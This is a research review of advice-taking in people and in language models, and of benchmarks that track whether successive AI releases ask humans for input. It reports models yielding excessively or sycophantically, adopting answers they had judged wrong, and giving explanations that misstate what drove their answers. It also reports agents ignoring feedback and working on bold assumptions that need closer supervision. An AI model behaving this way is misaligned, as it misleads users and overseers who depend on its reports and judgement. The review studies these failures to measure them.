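| Average distance of the advice | More knowledgeable judges | Less knowledgeable judges |
|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 50 years | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 94 years | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Knowledgeable judges gave advice less weight the more it differed from their own answers. Yaniv suggests that they concluded from a very different answer that the advisor was wrong, while less knowledgeable judges concluded that they were wrong themselves. Assuming the advisor is wrong is often sensible for someone who is usually close to the truth, but it means that a knowledgeable judge who has made a large mistake will give little weight to the advice that could correct it.

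The effect of distance isn't settled. In Yaniv's third experiment, software created the advice by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years. The differences were smaller, and both groups gave distant advice less weight. But Hütter and Ache cite *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) as evidence that people give the most weight to advice at a moderate distance.

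Yaniv compared people who already differed in knowledge, whereas Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, created the difference by giving participants a low, medium or high level of training on a task. They then stopped giving feedback and made advice available. All participants took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, and they took more as the gap in experience grew. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attribute to a reluctance to reject help completely.

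The researchers also varied how important each judgement was. Experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, apparently to share responsibility when a mistake would be serious. According to the researchers, experience allowed people to treat important judgements differently. So experience gives people less reason to take advice overall, but it may also help them recognise when advice is most worth having.

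Task difficulty may also affect how people weigh advice, but a paper often cited for this, Gino and Moore (2007), is no longer good evidence for it. *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice* reported that people give advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones. This would matter for competence, since tasks become easier as a person gets better at them. Many Co-Authors is a project in which Francesca Gino's co-authors report who collected the data for their joint papers. On its page about the 2007 paper, Don Moore wrote in November 2024 that he believes Gino collected, entered and analysed the data. He never had the raw data himself. He added that a replication had failed to confirm the results and that he was unsure what to think of the paper's claims.

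### Confidence and power

People who feel sure of an answer have less reason to change it, whether or not it is right. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011), 63 students estimated tuition fees at seven US universities and rated their confidence. They then saw estimates that were attributed to another student but were actually the true fees rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. The students' first estimates were off by an average of $9,142. Adopting the advice fully would have removed nearly all of that error, but on average they moved 45% of the way towards it.

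The more confident students moved less toward the advice (a correlation of −0.45), and so did those who felt they had more power over other people (−0.33). Confidence had little to do with accuracy. Its correlation with the size of a student's error was −0.11, too small to distinguish from chance in a group this size. The students could not know that the advice was nearly perfect, so moving only partway was not foolish in itself, but the most confident students had no good reason to move less than the others.

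See and colleagues argue that power makes people more confident and that confidence makes them take less advice. They surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree, most of whom were still working full time. Participants rated their own power and confidence, and their colleagues rated how open they were to advice. People with more power were rated slightly less open to advice, but only after the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the colleagues had worked with the person and whether they considered the person a good leader. The raw correlation was −0.09 and not significant. In two further experiments, the researchers manipulated power instead of measuring it, and it also reduced advice taking. In the last one, participants with more power gave less accurate final answers.

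Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, report much larger effects. In their first experiment, 107 students estimated people's weights from photographs. One group then wrote a few sentences about a time they had power over someone, a second group about a time someone had power over them, and a control group about a trip to the supermarket. The students then saw advice and estimated again. Those who had written about having power ignored the advice in 66% of judgements, compared with 34% in the control group and 26% among those who had written about lacking power.

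In a second experiment, students estimated the value of coins in a jar. The mean weight of advice was 0.14 for those who had written about having power and 0.63 for those who had written about lacking it. The low-power students ignored 9% of estimates from advisors who had practised with feedback and 23% of estimates from advisors who had not. The high-power students ignored roughly 70% of both. A third experiment found a similar pattern with advisors from the top 5% of earlier participants, and the high-power students advised by these experts also reported feeling more competitive. In a fourth, encouraging powerful participants to feel cooperative towards the advisor led them to give experts' advice more weight than novices' advice.

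These effects are remarkably large for a short writing exercise. Gino also co-authored this work, and although Moore's note concerns only the 2007 paper, results this large need independent replication before anyone relies on them. There is stronger evidence linking confidence to discounting advice than linking power to it.

### Is discounting a mistake?

The usual argument that discounting advice is a mistake is that averaging cancels errors. Suppose a manager expects 100 orders and a colleague expects 140. If the true number is 120, the average is exactly right, though if it is 90, the average is worse than the manager's own estimate. But when two people's errors are independent, equally large on average and not biased in either direction, the average has half the error variance of either estimate. A judge with no reason to think either person is more accurate should therefore give the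 advice a weight of 0.5.

A judge who really is more accurate should give it less. Bednarik and Schultze worked out how much. Let m be the variance of the advisor's errors divided by the variance of the judge's errors, so that m is above 1 when the judge is the more accurate of the two. With independent, unbiased and normally distributed errors,

best weight of advice = 1 / (1 + m)

The table applies their formulas to four cases. The last two columns give the error variance of the final estimate as a percentage of the variance of the judge's first estimate. Anything above 100% means the judge would have done better to ignore the advice.

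| Judge's typical error, compared with the advisor's | m | Best weight of advice | Variance left at the best weight | Variance left after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.25 | 0.80 | 20% | 31% |
| The same | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Half as large | 4 | 0.20 | 80% | 125% |
| A third as large | 9 | 0.10 | 90% | 250% |

A weight of 0.20 on advice is exactly right for a judge whose typical error is half the advisor's. Once the advisor's mean squared error is more than three times the judge's, averaging the two estimates makes the judge less accurate. Someone who sees only that an expert moved 20% of the way toward the advice can't tell whether the expert is discounting it too much.

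This defence doesn't work for a whole group of judges advised by their peers, because they can't all be better than one another. In Yaniv's first experiment, 28 of the 30 students gave advice an average weight below 0.5. Putting the students' and advisors' average errors into the formula gives a best weight of roughly 0.47 for the more knowledgeable half and 0.64 for the rest. The actual weights were 0.20 and 0.33. The more knowledgeable students were right to give advice less weight than the others did, but both groups gave it far too little. Yaniv's own calculation, which finds the best weight for each answer after the fact, gives an average of 0.44.

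Judges lose little accuracy when they discount advice from someone as accurate as they are. Bednarik and Schultze also consider a judge who misjudges m by a factor p, and so weights advice by 1 / (1 + pm). A judge who is as accurate as the advisor (m = 1) but believes that m is 3 gives advice a weight of 0.25, close to what Yaniv observed. The final estimate then has 62.5% of the original variance, compared with 50% for averaging, so the judge still gets three quarters of the possible improvement. Similarly, if the students in Yaniv's data had added 0.17 to every weight, their errors would have shrunk by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant. Judges lose much more accuracy by discounting when the advisor is far better than they are, as in the tuition experiment.

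Another explanation is that discounting is a reasonable response to what the judge knows. Yaniv points out that judges can recall their own reasons but usually see only the advisor's number. A student who dated the Suez Canal to 1905 may remember a connection with some other event, but has no idea why the advisor said 1830. It makes sense for judges to favour the answer they have more evidence for. This would also explain why knowledgeable people discount more, since they have more reasons to recall.

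This explanation doesn't fully excuse judges, because they could remember that the advisor probably had reasons too. There is also evidence against it. Hütter and Ache describe an experiment by Soll and Mannes in which participants made predictions from a set of cues. Showing participants the cues again while they revised their predictions did not change how much they used advice, although it should have made their own reasons easier to recall. Hütter and Ache reply that repeating old information may have little effect.

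The formula has a weakness of its own. It implies that a judge should never ignore advice completely, but this depends on the errors being independent. People who learned from the same sources tend to make the same mistakes. If σ_J and σ_A are the typical errors of the judge and the advisor, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight becomes

(σ_J² − ρσ_Jσ_A) / (σ_J² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Jσ_A)

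For a judge whose typical error is half the advisor's, the best weight on the advisor's estimate is 0.20 when their errors are independent and zero when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the estimate then adds nothing the judge can use. An expert can therefore be right to ignore a less able colleague with the same training but wrong to ignore an equally unreliable outsider. When the judge and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 at any correlation below 1, but averaging reduces error less as the correlation rises.

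### Seeking advice and using it

In nearly all of these experiments, judges see the advice on the screen without asking for it. Fewer than 5% of the studies in the meta-analysis let judges choose whether to receive advice. The findings about how people weigh advice therefore provide little evidence about whether they ask for it.

Hütter and Ache's second and third experiments address this question more directly. Students estimated the calories in 20 dishes and saw one piece of advice about each. Before giving a final answer, they could look at as many further estimates as they liked, up to a limit of 20 in the second experiment. In that experiment, with 44 participants, the advice about a dish was either all close to the student's first estimate (about 26 calories away on average) or all far from it (about 246). Students looked at 7.3 estimates when the advice was close and 8.8 when it was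 far. This is encouraging, because people who wanted only reassurance would have looked at more advice when it agreed with them.

In the third experiment, with 58 participants, only the first piece of advice was deliberately close or distant. The rest came at random from a realistic spread of estimates. One disagreement at the start raised the average from 9.8 estimates to 10.7.

The students gave little weight to the advice they sought. Someone who weighted every estimate equally, including their own, would give the average of nine pieces of advice a weight of 0.9. In the third experiment, students looked at about ten estimates per dish but gave their average a weight of only 0.15 to 0.22. Looking at ten more estimates was associated with a rise in weight of only about 0.15 in the second experiment and 0.07 in the third. Under equal weighting, going from one estimate to eleven would raise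 the weight from 0.50 to 0.92. Because the students chose how many estimates to look at, part of the rise may reflect how unsure they already were.

The students could see more advice with one click, and they received the first piece whether they wanted it or not. The experiments therefore measure whether people seek more advice after hearing one opinion. They don't show how growing expertise would affect a worker's decision to interrupt a busy colleague for a first opinion.

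### Predictions for a decision maker who becomes more competent

The findings suggest several things that might happen as a person or an agent improves while its advisor stays the same.

**Agents will give advice less weight as they improve, and some of that drop will be justified.** If a decision maker is as accurate as its advisor and then halves its typical error, the best weight to give the advice falls from 0.50 to 0.20, assuming independent errors. Yaniv's results suggest that the actual weight will be lower than the best one both before and after the improvement. To check whether an agent discounts advice too much, researchers need to measure the accuracy of both the agent and its advisor, because a drop in weight from one version to the next could be justified by greater accuracy.

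**Confidence will matter more than accuracy.** Suppose the decision maker's typical error falls by only 10%, but it believes that the error has halved. It should then give advice a weight of about 0.45, but it will give it 0.20. Such a misjudgement is plausible, because See and colleagues' results with students suggest that people's confidence can be a poor guide to their accuracy.

**Advice that signals a large mistake may have the least influence.** This follows from the behaviour of Yaniv's more knowledgeable judges. A competent decision maker might accept small corrections but dismiss advice that its whole approach is wrong. Averaging over many small corrections would hide this, so a test should include some large ones. This prediction is less certain than the one about confidence, because results conflict on how the distance between the advice and the judge's initial opinion affects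 the advice's influence.

**Advice may keep its influence where the stakes are high.** Harvey and Fischer's experienced participants took twice as much advice on the judgements that mattered most. So if the average weight given to advice falls, the decision maker may sensibly be relying on itself for minor matters while still listening on important ones. Researchers can check for this by reporting the weight separately for high-stakes and low-stakes decisions.

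An agent could keep asking for input as often as before while changing its answers less and less in response. The students in Hütter and Ache's study similarly looked at many estimates but changed their own only a little.

These are hypotheses about AI agents, and the human experiments are not evidence for them. Apart from Harvey and Fischer's training study, the studies of knowledge compare people who already differed in how much they knew, and none of the studies followed people as they improved over years. The explanations for the human results also may not apply to models. A person remembers private reasons for an estimate, but a language model may have both its earlier reasoning and the user's reply in its context, and nobody has shown that it has anything like a feeling of power or rivalry. Training could even lead a model to give people's opinions too much weight rather than too little.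 Researchers have begun to test these questions by applying the same measures to models.

The experiments also use factual questions, which judge and advisor can both get wrong, whereas many of an agent's questions are about what a person wants. If a manager says the report should use fiscal quarters, the agent can't sensibly average that answer with its own guess of calendar quarters.

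## How language models weigh what people tell them

An agent may ignore a correct answer to its question, or accept a mistaken one that contradicts its own files. To tell whether an agent gives an answer the right weight, researchers need to know what it would have done without the answer, how reliable the person is, and how much an ideal reasoner would have changed its mind. Models are easier to study than people in that a researcher can ask a model the same question many times without it remembering earlier attempts, and can often read the exact probability it assigns to each possible reply.

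### A model's opinion before and after

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied twelve open models of up to 70 billion parameters, in more than ten million trials. In one of their examples, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which comes to 127, and a calculator reports 137. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model the problem alone, 48 times, and count how often it is right.
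2. Compute how probable the model finds particular answers, such as 137, before anyone suggests them.
3. Give it the problem with a suggested answer, either in a user's sentence or as a tool's output, and measure the probabilities again.
4. In a separate trial, ask it only to judge whether the suggested answer is correct.

The change between steps 2 and 3 roughly follows this equation:

log [p(v) / p(y)] = w × log [q(v) / q(y)] + φ

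Here v is the suggested answer, y is any other answer, q is a probability before the suggestion and p is a probability after it. The model shrinks its original odds by the factor w, then adds a term φ that favours the suggested answer. For a reasoner that follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, w is exactly 1. The source's reliability affects only φ, so the benchmark for w is the same however reliable the source is.

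Suppose that only 127 and 137 are plausible, that the model gives 127 a 90% chance, and that the calculator is right 80% of the time. The model's odds are 9 to 1 for 127, and the calculator's report favors 137 by 4 to 1. An ideal reasoner combines these into odds of 2.25 to 1 for 127 and keeps its answer. If w is 0.4, the model's original odds shrink to about 2.4 to 1. After the same report, 127 has a 38% chance, so the model switches to the wrong answer.

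Nine of the models did the arithmetic problems, and the weight they gave their own opinion ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. This weight was higher when the suggestion came from a user (0.30 to 0.85) than when it came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44). Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, gave its own opinion a weight of 0.60 with a user's suggestion and zero with a tool's. All nine models accepted more wrong answers when the user wrote "my calculator showed" the answer than when the user only said they believed it, although anyone can type either sentence.

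Models were most easily misled by mistakes they tended to make themselves. Gemma 4 31B accepted 65% of suggestions that matched its own most common wrong answer, but only 6% of other, comparable wrong answers. A reviewer who shares an agent's misconceptions is therefore a poor safeguard, even if the reviewer makes few mistakes overall.

### When a suggestion helps and when it harms

Suggesting a wrong answer that is close to the right one can help a model on hard problems, where it would probably have failed anyway, but hurt it on easy ones, where it may abandon a correct answer. On problems that models solved only 0.4% of the time alone, such a suggestion raised their success rate to 15.6%, perhaps because it gave them a rough idea of the right answer. It cut their success rate to 22% on problems they had solved 76% of the time, and to 41% on problems they had always solved.

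The reliability a source needs therefore depends on who is listening. Let G be the model's accuracy alone, P⁺ its accuracy after a correct suggestion and P⁻ its accuracy after a wrong one. A source that is right with probability r gives an accuracy of rP⁺ + (1 − r)P⁻. If P⁺ is larger than P⁻, consulting the source improves on G only when

r > (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

For a model that always repeats what it hears, P⁺ is 1 and P⁻ is 0, so the condition becomes r > G, which is the ask-or-guess inequality for a question that takes no time. The source would have to be right more than 74% of the time on the problems models solved 76% of the time, if a correct suggestion raised success to 95%. On the hardest problems the threshold is below zero, so even a source that is always slightly wrong helps.

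In eight of the nine models, the threshold rose from below zero to at least 0.95 as competence increased. In the ninth, Qwen3-14B, it reached 0.68. In five models, the threshold exceeded 1 over some range of competence, meaning that even correct suggestions lowered their accuracy. Extra information would never make an ideal reasoner less accurate in this way.

This doesn't mean that capable models should stop consulting people. Kawada and Kellis also calculated how accuracy would change with a source that is right 80% of the time and nearly right the rest. Compared with consulting it only when it helps, always consulting it would lower accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points, while never consulting it would lower accuracy by 18 to 35 points. The harm comes from accepting wrong suggestions, so a model that got better at rejecting them could keep asking.

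### Using answers the model has rejected

Language models can adopt a wrong suggestion even when they are able to recognise that it is wrong. Some of the problems were logic puzzles, in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Finding a valid setting is hard, but checking one only requires going down the list. When the researchers asked for a verdict on invalid settings and let the models show their working, eleven of the twelve models rejected 90–100% of them. When the same settings were presented as suggested solutions, the models adopted 93–100% of the ones they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted all of the invalid settings, having rejected all of them when asked for a verdict.

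In cases where their checking was informative, models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected on physics and biology problems. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate, 99.4%, on a task that involved finding protein-coding stretches of DNA.

The puzzle result has some weaknesses. The checking test that let models reason first contained only invalid settings, so a model could have scored perfectly by calling everything invalid. A separate test on single conditions included valid cases, and eleven models scored between 67% and 100% on it, where guessing would give 50%. Most models also answered the science problems almost at once, even though they had room to reason at length. Gemma 4 31B, the exception, adopted 45% of wrong answers when it reasoned least and 21% when it reasoned most, so an agent that reasons at length before acting may do better than these figures suggest.

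A model's explanation is also an unreliable guide to what decided its answer. The researchers altered the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B so that it stopped adopting a suggested value. Before answering, it still called the value correct in 58 of 60 cases, and after answering, it called the value incorrect in all 60. An agent might similarly write that the manager's dates contradict the files and still use them. Anyone testing an agent should check the finished work as well as the agent's comments on the advice.

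### Changing an answer after disagreement

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave models advice and stated how accurate the advisor was. Most of their analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. They then told it that another language model, correct for instance 70% of the time, had chosen the same option or the other one, or they withheld the advisor's choice. The advisor was fictitious. In half of the conditions, the model could see its own first answer.

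With two options, an ideal reasoner changes its answer only if the advisor is more likely to be right than the reasoner is. Gemma changed its answer far more readily than that. The table shows results for cases where the advice opposed Gemma's first answer and Gemma could not see that answer.

| Stated accuracy of the advisor | An ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not if its confidence was below |
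|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking because an advisor who is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far. Suppose a model is 80% sure and an advisor with 70% accuracy disagrees. Bayes' rule would lower its confidence 17 points to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would leave it at about 37%, so it would switch.

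Gemma was less likely to change its first answer when it could see it. It changed 32.5% of its answers when the first one was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible, although a visible answer adds no information. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, the difference disappeared. GPT-4o, o1-preview and the larger Gemma 3 27B were also less likely to change an answer they could see.

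An agent can usually see its own plan, so its normal situation is closer to the condition in which the model could see its first answer. The two errors partly cancelled in that condition. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was about 9 points too high on average when the answer was visible, but 30 points too low when it was hidden. If a harness shortens a long session and drops the plan, the agent might suddenly become much easier to sway.

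This study also suggests a problem with the benchmark of 1 in Kawada and Kellis. That benchmark assumes a model's initial probabilities are well calibrated, but raw probabilities are often too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide Gemma 3 12B's log-odds by 3.3 before its confidence matched its accuracy. A reasoner that knew it was this overconfident should give its raw log-odds a weight of about 0.30. Some of the apparent excess may therefore be a sensible correction. But the correction should be the same whoever makes the suggestion, so it can't explain why models discount their own opinion more when the suggestion comes from a tool than when it comes from a user.

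Both studies found that models yield too much. People more often yield too little, moving about 39% of the way towards advice on average. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found the same tendency in people when the advisor was an AI recommending pension investments.

### Experts, friends and other models

An agent may receive conflicting advice from its manager and from another agent. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested four models on yes-or-no questions after telling them that one, three, five or nine others had all given the same answer. They described the others as friends, experts or language models, and made their shared answer correct half the time.

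Without advice, models got 10–12% of reading comprehension questions wrong. They gave the suggested wrong answer in 16.0% of cases when told that nine language models had chosen it, and in 36.5% when told that nine experts had. Friends had about as little influence as language models. In a second experiment, the models received conflicting advice from one human and one language model. When they changed their answers, they moved towards the human 81–95% of the time if the human was an expert, depending on the type of question, but only 28–40% of the time if the human was a friend.

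The description of a source seems to influence language models more than it once did. *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (Anagnostidis and Bulian, 2024) found that suggested answers easily swayed Llama 2, Mixtral and Falcon, but that the stated authority of the source made only a small difference.

The models couldn't know that the experts were right only half the time, so the experts' influence doesn't show that models trust experts too much. If nine experts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their agreement should outweigh a model's 88% confidence in its own answer by about 280 to 1. By that standard, following the experts in 36.5% of cases is too little. The experiment shows which sources have more influence, but it could show whether any has too much only if the models knew how accurate the sources were.

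### Is it flattery?

A common explanation for excessive yielding is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training often rewards answers that people like, and people tend to like agreement. If sycophancy were the whole explanation, a model would yield mainly to the user, and mainly when the user would see the result.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested both predictions on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They added a wrong suggestion to multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. Users swayed the models more than an unnamed third party did, so users do have some special influence. But experts, textbooks and tools swayed the models far more than users did. When a user and a more credible source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer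 usually switched to that source's answer.

The researchers also told the models that only an independent grader would see their answers, and checked that the models understood this. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect as before, so the models were not just adjusting their answers to please whoever was reading. Training on human approval could still have created a general habit of agreeing that appears with any audience. Flattery is also a poor explanation for the change-of-mind study, where supporting advice had almost exactly the right weight.

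Making a model less agreeable can make it worse at accepting corrections. In another comparison, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions and 98% of those from credible sources. Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%, so it accepted at most 54% of the correct suggestions from credible sources. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates. In two small open models, switching off 1,000 weights linked to sycophancy also made the models less responsive to correct information.

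Current models therefore differ widely, and some yield too little. On one scale of *Pander Score* (2026), which measures deference to users' beliefs, Grok-4-1-fast scores 84 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 12. An agent can also fail to act on feedback that it has no reason to doubt. In *Seq@K* (2026), Yen, Yang and colleagues gave models feedback after each failed attempt at a task and examined 842 revisions. The models dealt with all of the feedback in 44% of revisions, some of it in 34%, and none of it in 22%. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted the same code in 48% of its code revisions. GPT-5.2, playing an advisor on side jobs who was supposed to decline other topics, answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. After receiving feedback that it should have declined, it still answered in every revision and changed only the side job it recommended.

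### From quizzes to agents

In these experiments, apart from the work on revisions, the model gives a short answer to a question with a known solution and has no chance to investigate. An agent that doubts its manager's reply can look in the database, try the change on a copy or ask how the manager knows. Most of the models are also old or small. Kawada and Kellis tested only open models, on synthetic problems, and Kumaran and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025. The results show kinds of mistakes that agents could make, but not how often today's best agents make them.

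The same method could work for agents. Suppose the reporting agent has to decide whether the amounts in a sales table already exclude refunds. The testers know the answer, and they proceed as follows:

1. Let the agent investigate, then record its plan and how likely it thinks each reading is.
2. Copy the session at that point. Leave one copy without input, and in the others add a message from a reviewer who agrees or disagrees.
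3. State the reviewer's accuracy, for example 50%, 70% or 90%, and make sure that the reviewer really is right that often.
4. Record the revised plan, then let the agent finish and check whether the report follows it.
5. Compare the revision with the one that Bayes' rule would produce.

If the agent is 80% sure that the amounts exclude refunds and a reviewer who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63% and it should keep its plan. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, its confidence should fall to 31% and it should change its plan. An agent that changes its plan in both cases yields too much, and one that changes it in neither yields too little. The testers can also measure the size of the shift. If the agent's confidence falls from 80% to 40% after the 70% reviewer's objection, its log-odds have moved by 1.79, about twice the correct shift of 0.85.

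Calculating the ideal revision requires a realistic starting confidence. Agents tend to overestimate their chances of success, so testers should first measure how often the agent is right when it claims to be, say, 95% sure. If it is right 80% of the time, the calculation should start from 80%. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer and the agent make independent mistakes.

Some agents will respond by checking a few refunds in the database, which is often better than either accepting or rejecting the advice. Testers should record this as a separate response and include some decisions that the agent can't settle by checking files, so that it has to weigh the advice. They can also compare final accuracy without stated probabilities. If an agent is right 80% of the time alone, 96% after correct advice and 40% after wrong advice, the formula above gives a threshold of 71%, so a reviewer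 who is right 70% of the time would make this agent slightly less accurate.

The test should vary who gives the advice. *BASIL* (2025) compares the effect of a user's opinion with that of an unnamed third party and scores the shifts against Bayes' rule. An agent test could do the same with a manager, a tool and another agent. The test should also include advice that warrants no change. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes coding agents that keep editing code that needs no further changes, a fault that most coding benchmarks don't penalise. In one set-up from *XYEval* (2026), a simulated user proposes an unhelpful action and drops the idea only after the agent has fully explained why it won't help.

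### When the person is the authority

Preferences need a separate version of the test. If the agent plans to break sales down by region and the manager says "by product", the agent should switch completely, however confident it was in its plan. Testers can record the original plan, state a preference that conflicts with it, and check whether the finished report follows the preference. They should also check that the agent doesn't apply the preference more widely than the manager intended, for example to every report when the manager meant only this quarter's.

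Preferences that the agent has to infer are harder to score, as when a manager might choose between several pairs of sample reports without explaining why. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) offers a possible standard. Its reference program estimates a person's taste in films as a set of eight weights, updates them after each choice between two films, and recommends the unseen film with the highest expected value. A similar program for reports could calculate how far a few choices should change the agent's plan.

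Some instructions combine a preference with a factual mistake. The manager may ask for fiscal quarters "to match last year's report" when last year's report used calendar quarters. The agent should point out the mistake before it continues, then do what the manager decides. Testers should score how the agent handles facts and preferences separately, because it is good judgement to resist a mistaken claim but disobedient to resist the manager's choice of layout. An average of the two scores could stay the same even if the agent got better at resisting mistaken claims and worse at following preferences.

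## Detecting a decline from one model release to the next

Several benchmarks have tested successive models from one developer on the same tasks. None was designed to detect a decline in asking for human input, but their results are the best public evidence on whether one is happening.

### Successive releases on the same tasks

The longest series comes from the HiL-Bench leaderboard, where Trinh and colleagues run most models in one harness. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 38% of the tasks, followed by 42% for Opus 4.7, 35% for 4.8, 57% for 5 and 59% for 5.5. GPT-5.3 Codex passed 4%, followed by 10% for GPT-5.4, 40% for 5.5, 32% for 5.6 Sol and 65% for 6 Astra. Kimi K2.6 passed 19%, followed by 43% for K3 and 61% for K3.1 Pro.

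Scores fell from one release to the next in two of the three series. Opus 4.8 scored 6.3 points below Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.3 points below GPT-5.5. Each score has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so two scores have to differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and both drops are smaller than that. The overall rises are much too large to be due to chance. But the scores don't measure asking alone, because passing also requires programming skill and the entries use different reasoning settings, from medium to maximum.

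In *SWE-JOURNEY*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly counted the questions that 13 models asked simulated users while working on 30 long programming projects. The simulated users ranged from people who can't code to software architects. A language model judged in which turns the models asked for user input and whether their questions were relevant. The paper includes three pairs of successive models from one developer.

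| Earlier and later model | Turns with a question | Turns with a relevant question |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 | 12.7%, 36.5% | 11.4%, 30.2% |
| Kimi K2.7, Kimi K3 | 28.3%, 36.2% | 23.5%, 30.4% |
| Hy3, Hy4-Preview | 54.1%, 55.9% | 42.5%, 47.2% |

The ask rate rose in two of the three pairs and hardly changed in the third. The same data suggest that a low ask rate isn't necessarily a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 19% of its turns and Claude Opus 5 in 55%, yet they passed almost the same share of the tests for new features (51.5% and 52.2%). GPT-5.6 Sol was also slightly less likely to misjudge which code the user wanted changed (29% of turns against 31%). The ask rate of a developer's models could therefore fall by two thirds from one release to the next with little harm to the work.

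In *SWE-Journey*, agents decide whether to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents ask when instructed to, using 100 tasks drawn from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork. An agent first questions a simulated client for as long as it likes. Two separate runs then continue from that conversation. In one, the agent writes the software, and in the other it answers questions about what the client wants. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on those questions and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.1%, a difference well outside the margins of error. But all nine models ended the conversation early, when the client had fully explained only 34–54% of the missing requirements on average, depending on the model.

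### More questions, but not always better ones

On the information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra asked for human input in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, the highest rates among the nine models. Both were among the three newest. The third, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, came out between them and asked in 2.0% of runs. The other six asked in 0–4.6%.

The researchers also ran every task with its original, complete instruction. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked questions in 21.1% of these runs, almost as often as when users had left things out, though the figure is rough because there were only 38 such runs per model. Across all tasks with simulated users' requests, only 15% of GPT-6 Astra's questions concerned an omitted requirement, compared with 24% for the nine models together and 42% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GPT-6 Astra therefore asked about 24 useful questions out of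 158, and DeepSeek about 27 out of 65. Although GPT-6 Astra had the highest ask rate, it found out no more than DeepSeek about what users had left out.

*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an older study of images, also found that larger or newer models weren't reliably better at asking for help. It gave 22 models questions that they couldn't answer from the picture, such as what was behind a block. Each model chose from a list of options, which let it guess, decline to answer, or ask the user for help, such as moving the block. The smallest version of InternVL3, with 1 billion parameters, reached the right answer in 27.1% of tasks, compared with 12.7% for the 8-billion version. LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, reached it in 24.8%, compared with 13.0% for the newer LLaVA-OV with 72 billion.

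The researchers then replaced the useful requests with absurd ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a sketch. InternVL3-8B correctly chose requests 90% less often, but one version of LLaVA-NeXT chose them more often, in 49% of cases instead of 37%. It seems to have been avoiding the "I do not know" option rather than judging that help would be useful. Most of the 22 models are small and now old, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, but the control using absurd requests is worth copying.

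Older models can also be good at clarification. On a set of open-ended questions in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), GPT-4.1 came closer to the best possible way of handling the conversation than every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The most direct claim of a decline is anecdotal. Mun logadan (2026), in *Why does Opus 5 feel worse to work with?*, wrote in August that Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable stop to ask when the user's intention is unclear, and that Opus 5 needs closer supervision because it doesn't. The blogger's colleagues agreed. Under the heading "Baseless speculation", the post suggests that training for benchmarks favours models that make bold assumptions. It gives no counts, and Opus 5 did much better on HiL-Bench than Opus 4.7 or 4.8. The blogger may still be right about everyday use, because HiL-Bench's instructions encourage questions, and a model can respond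 well to that encouragement but ask less without it. Testing this would require running all four models in the blogger's own harness.

### A test that separates the explanations

A repeated test holds the share of tasks with a gap constant by giving every release the same tasks, which the testers keep secret. Each task needs three versions:

- **A gap, with someone to ask.** This gives blocker recall and question precision.
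- **The same gap, with nobody to ask.** This shows how often the agent can work out or guess the answer.
- **No gap, with someone to ask.** This counts needless questions and checks that the agent can do the work.

For the quarterly report, the first two versions would leave out the kind of quarter and the third would state it.

Blocker recall depends on how many blockers an agent notices and how often it asks about the ones it notices. If a release notices 80% of the blockers and asks about 75% of those, its recall is 60%. If the next release's recall is 50%, it may still notice 80% but ask about only 62.5% of those, or it may notice only 67% and still ask about 75%. To tell which, the testers can copy the session just before the agent acts on a guess and ask the copy whether any information is missing. This doesn't affect the original session, much as the two runs in *SWE-Clar* can't affect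 each other.

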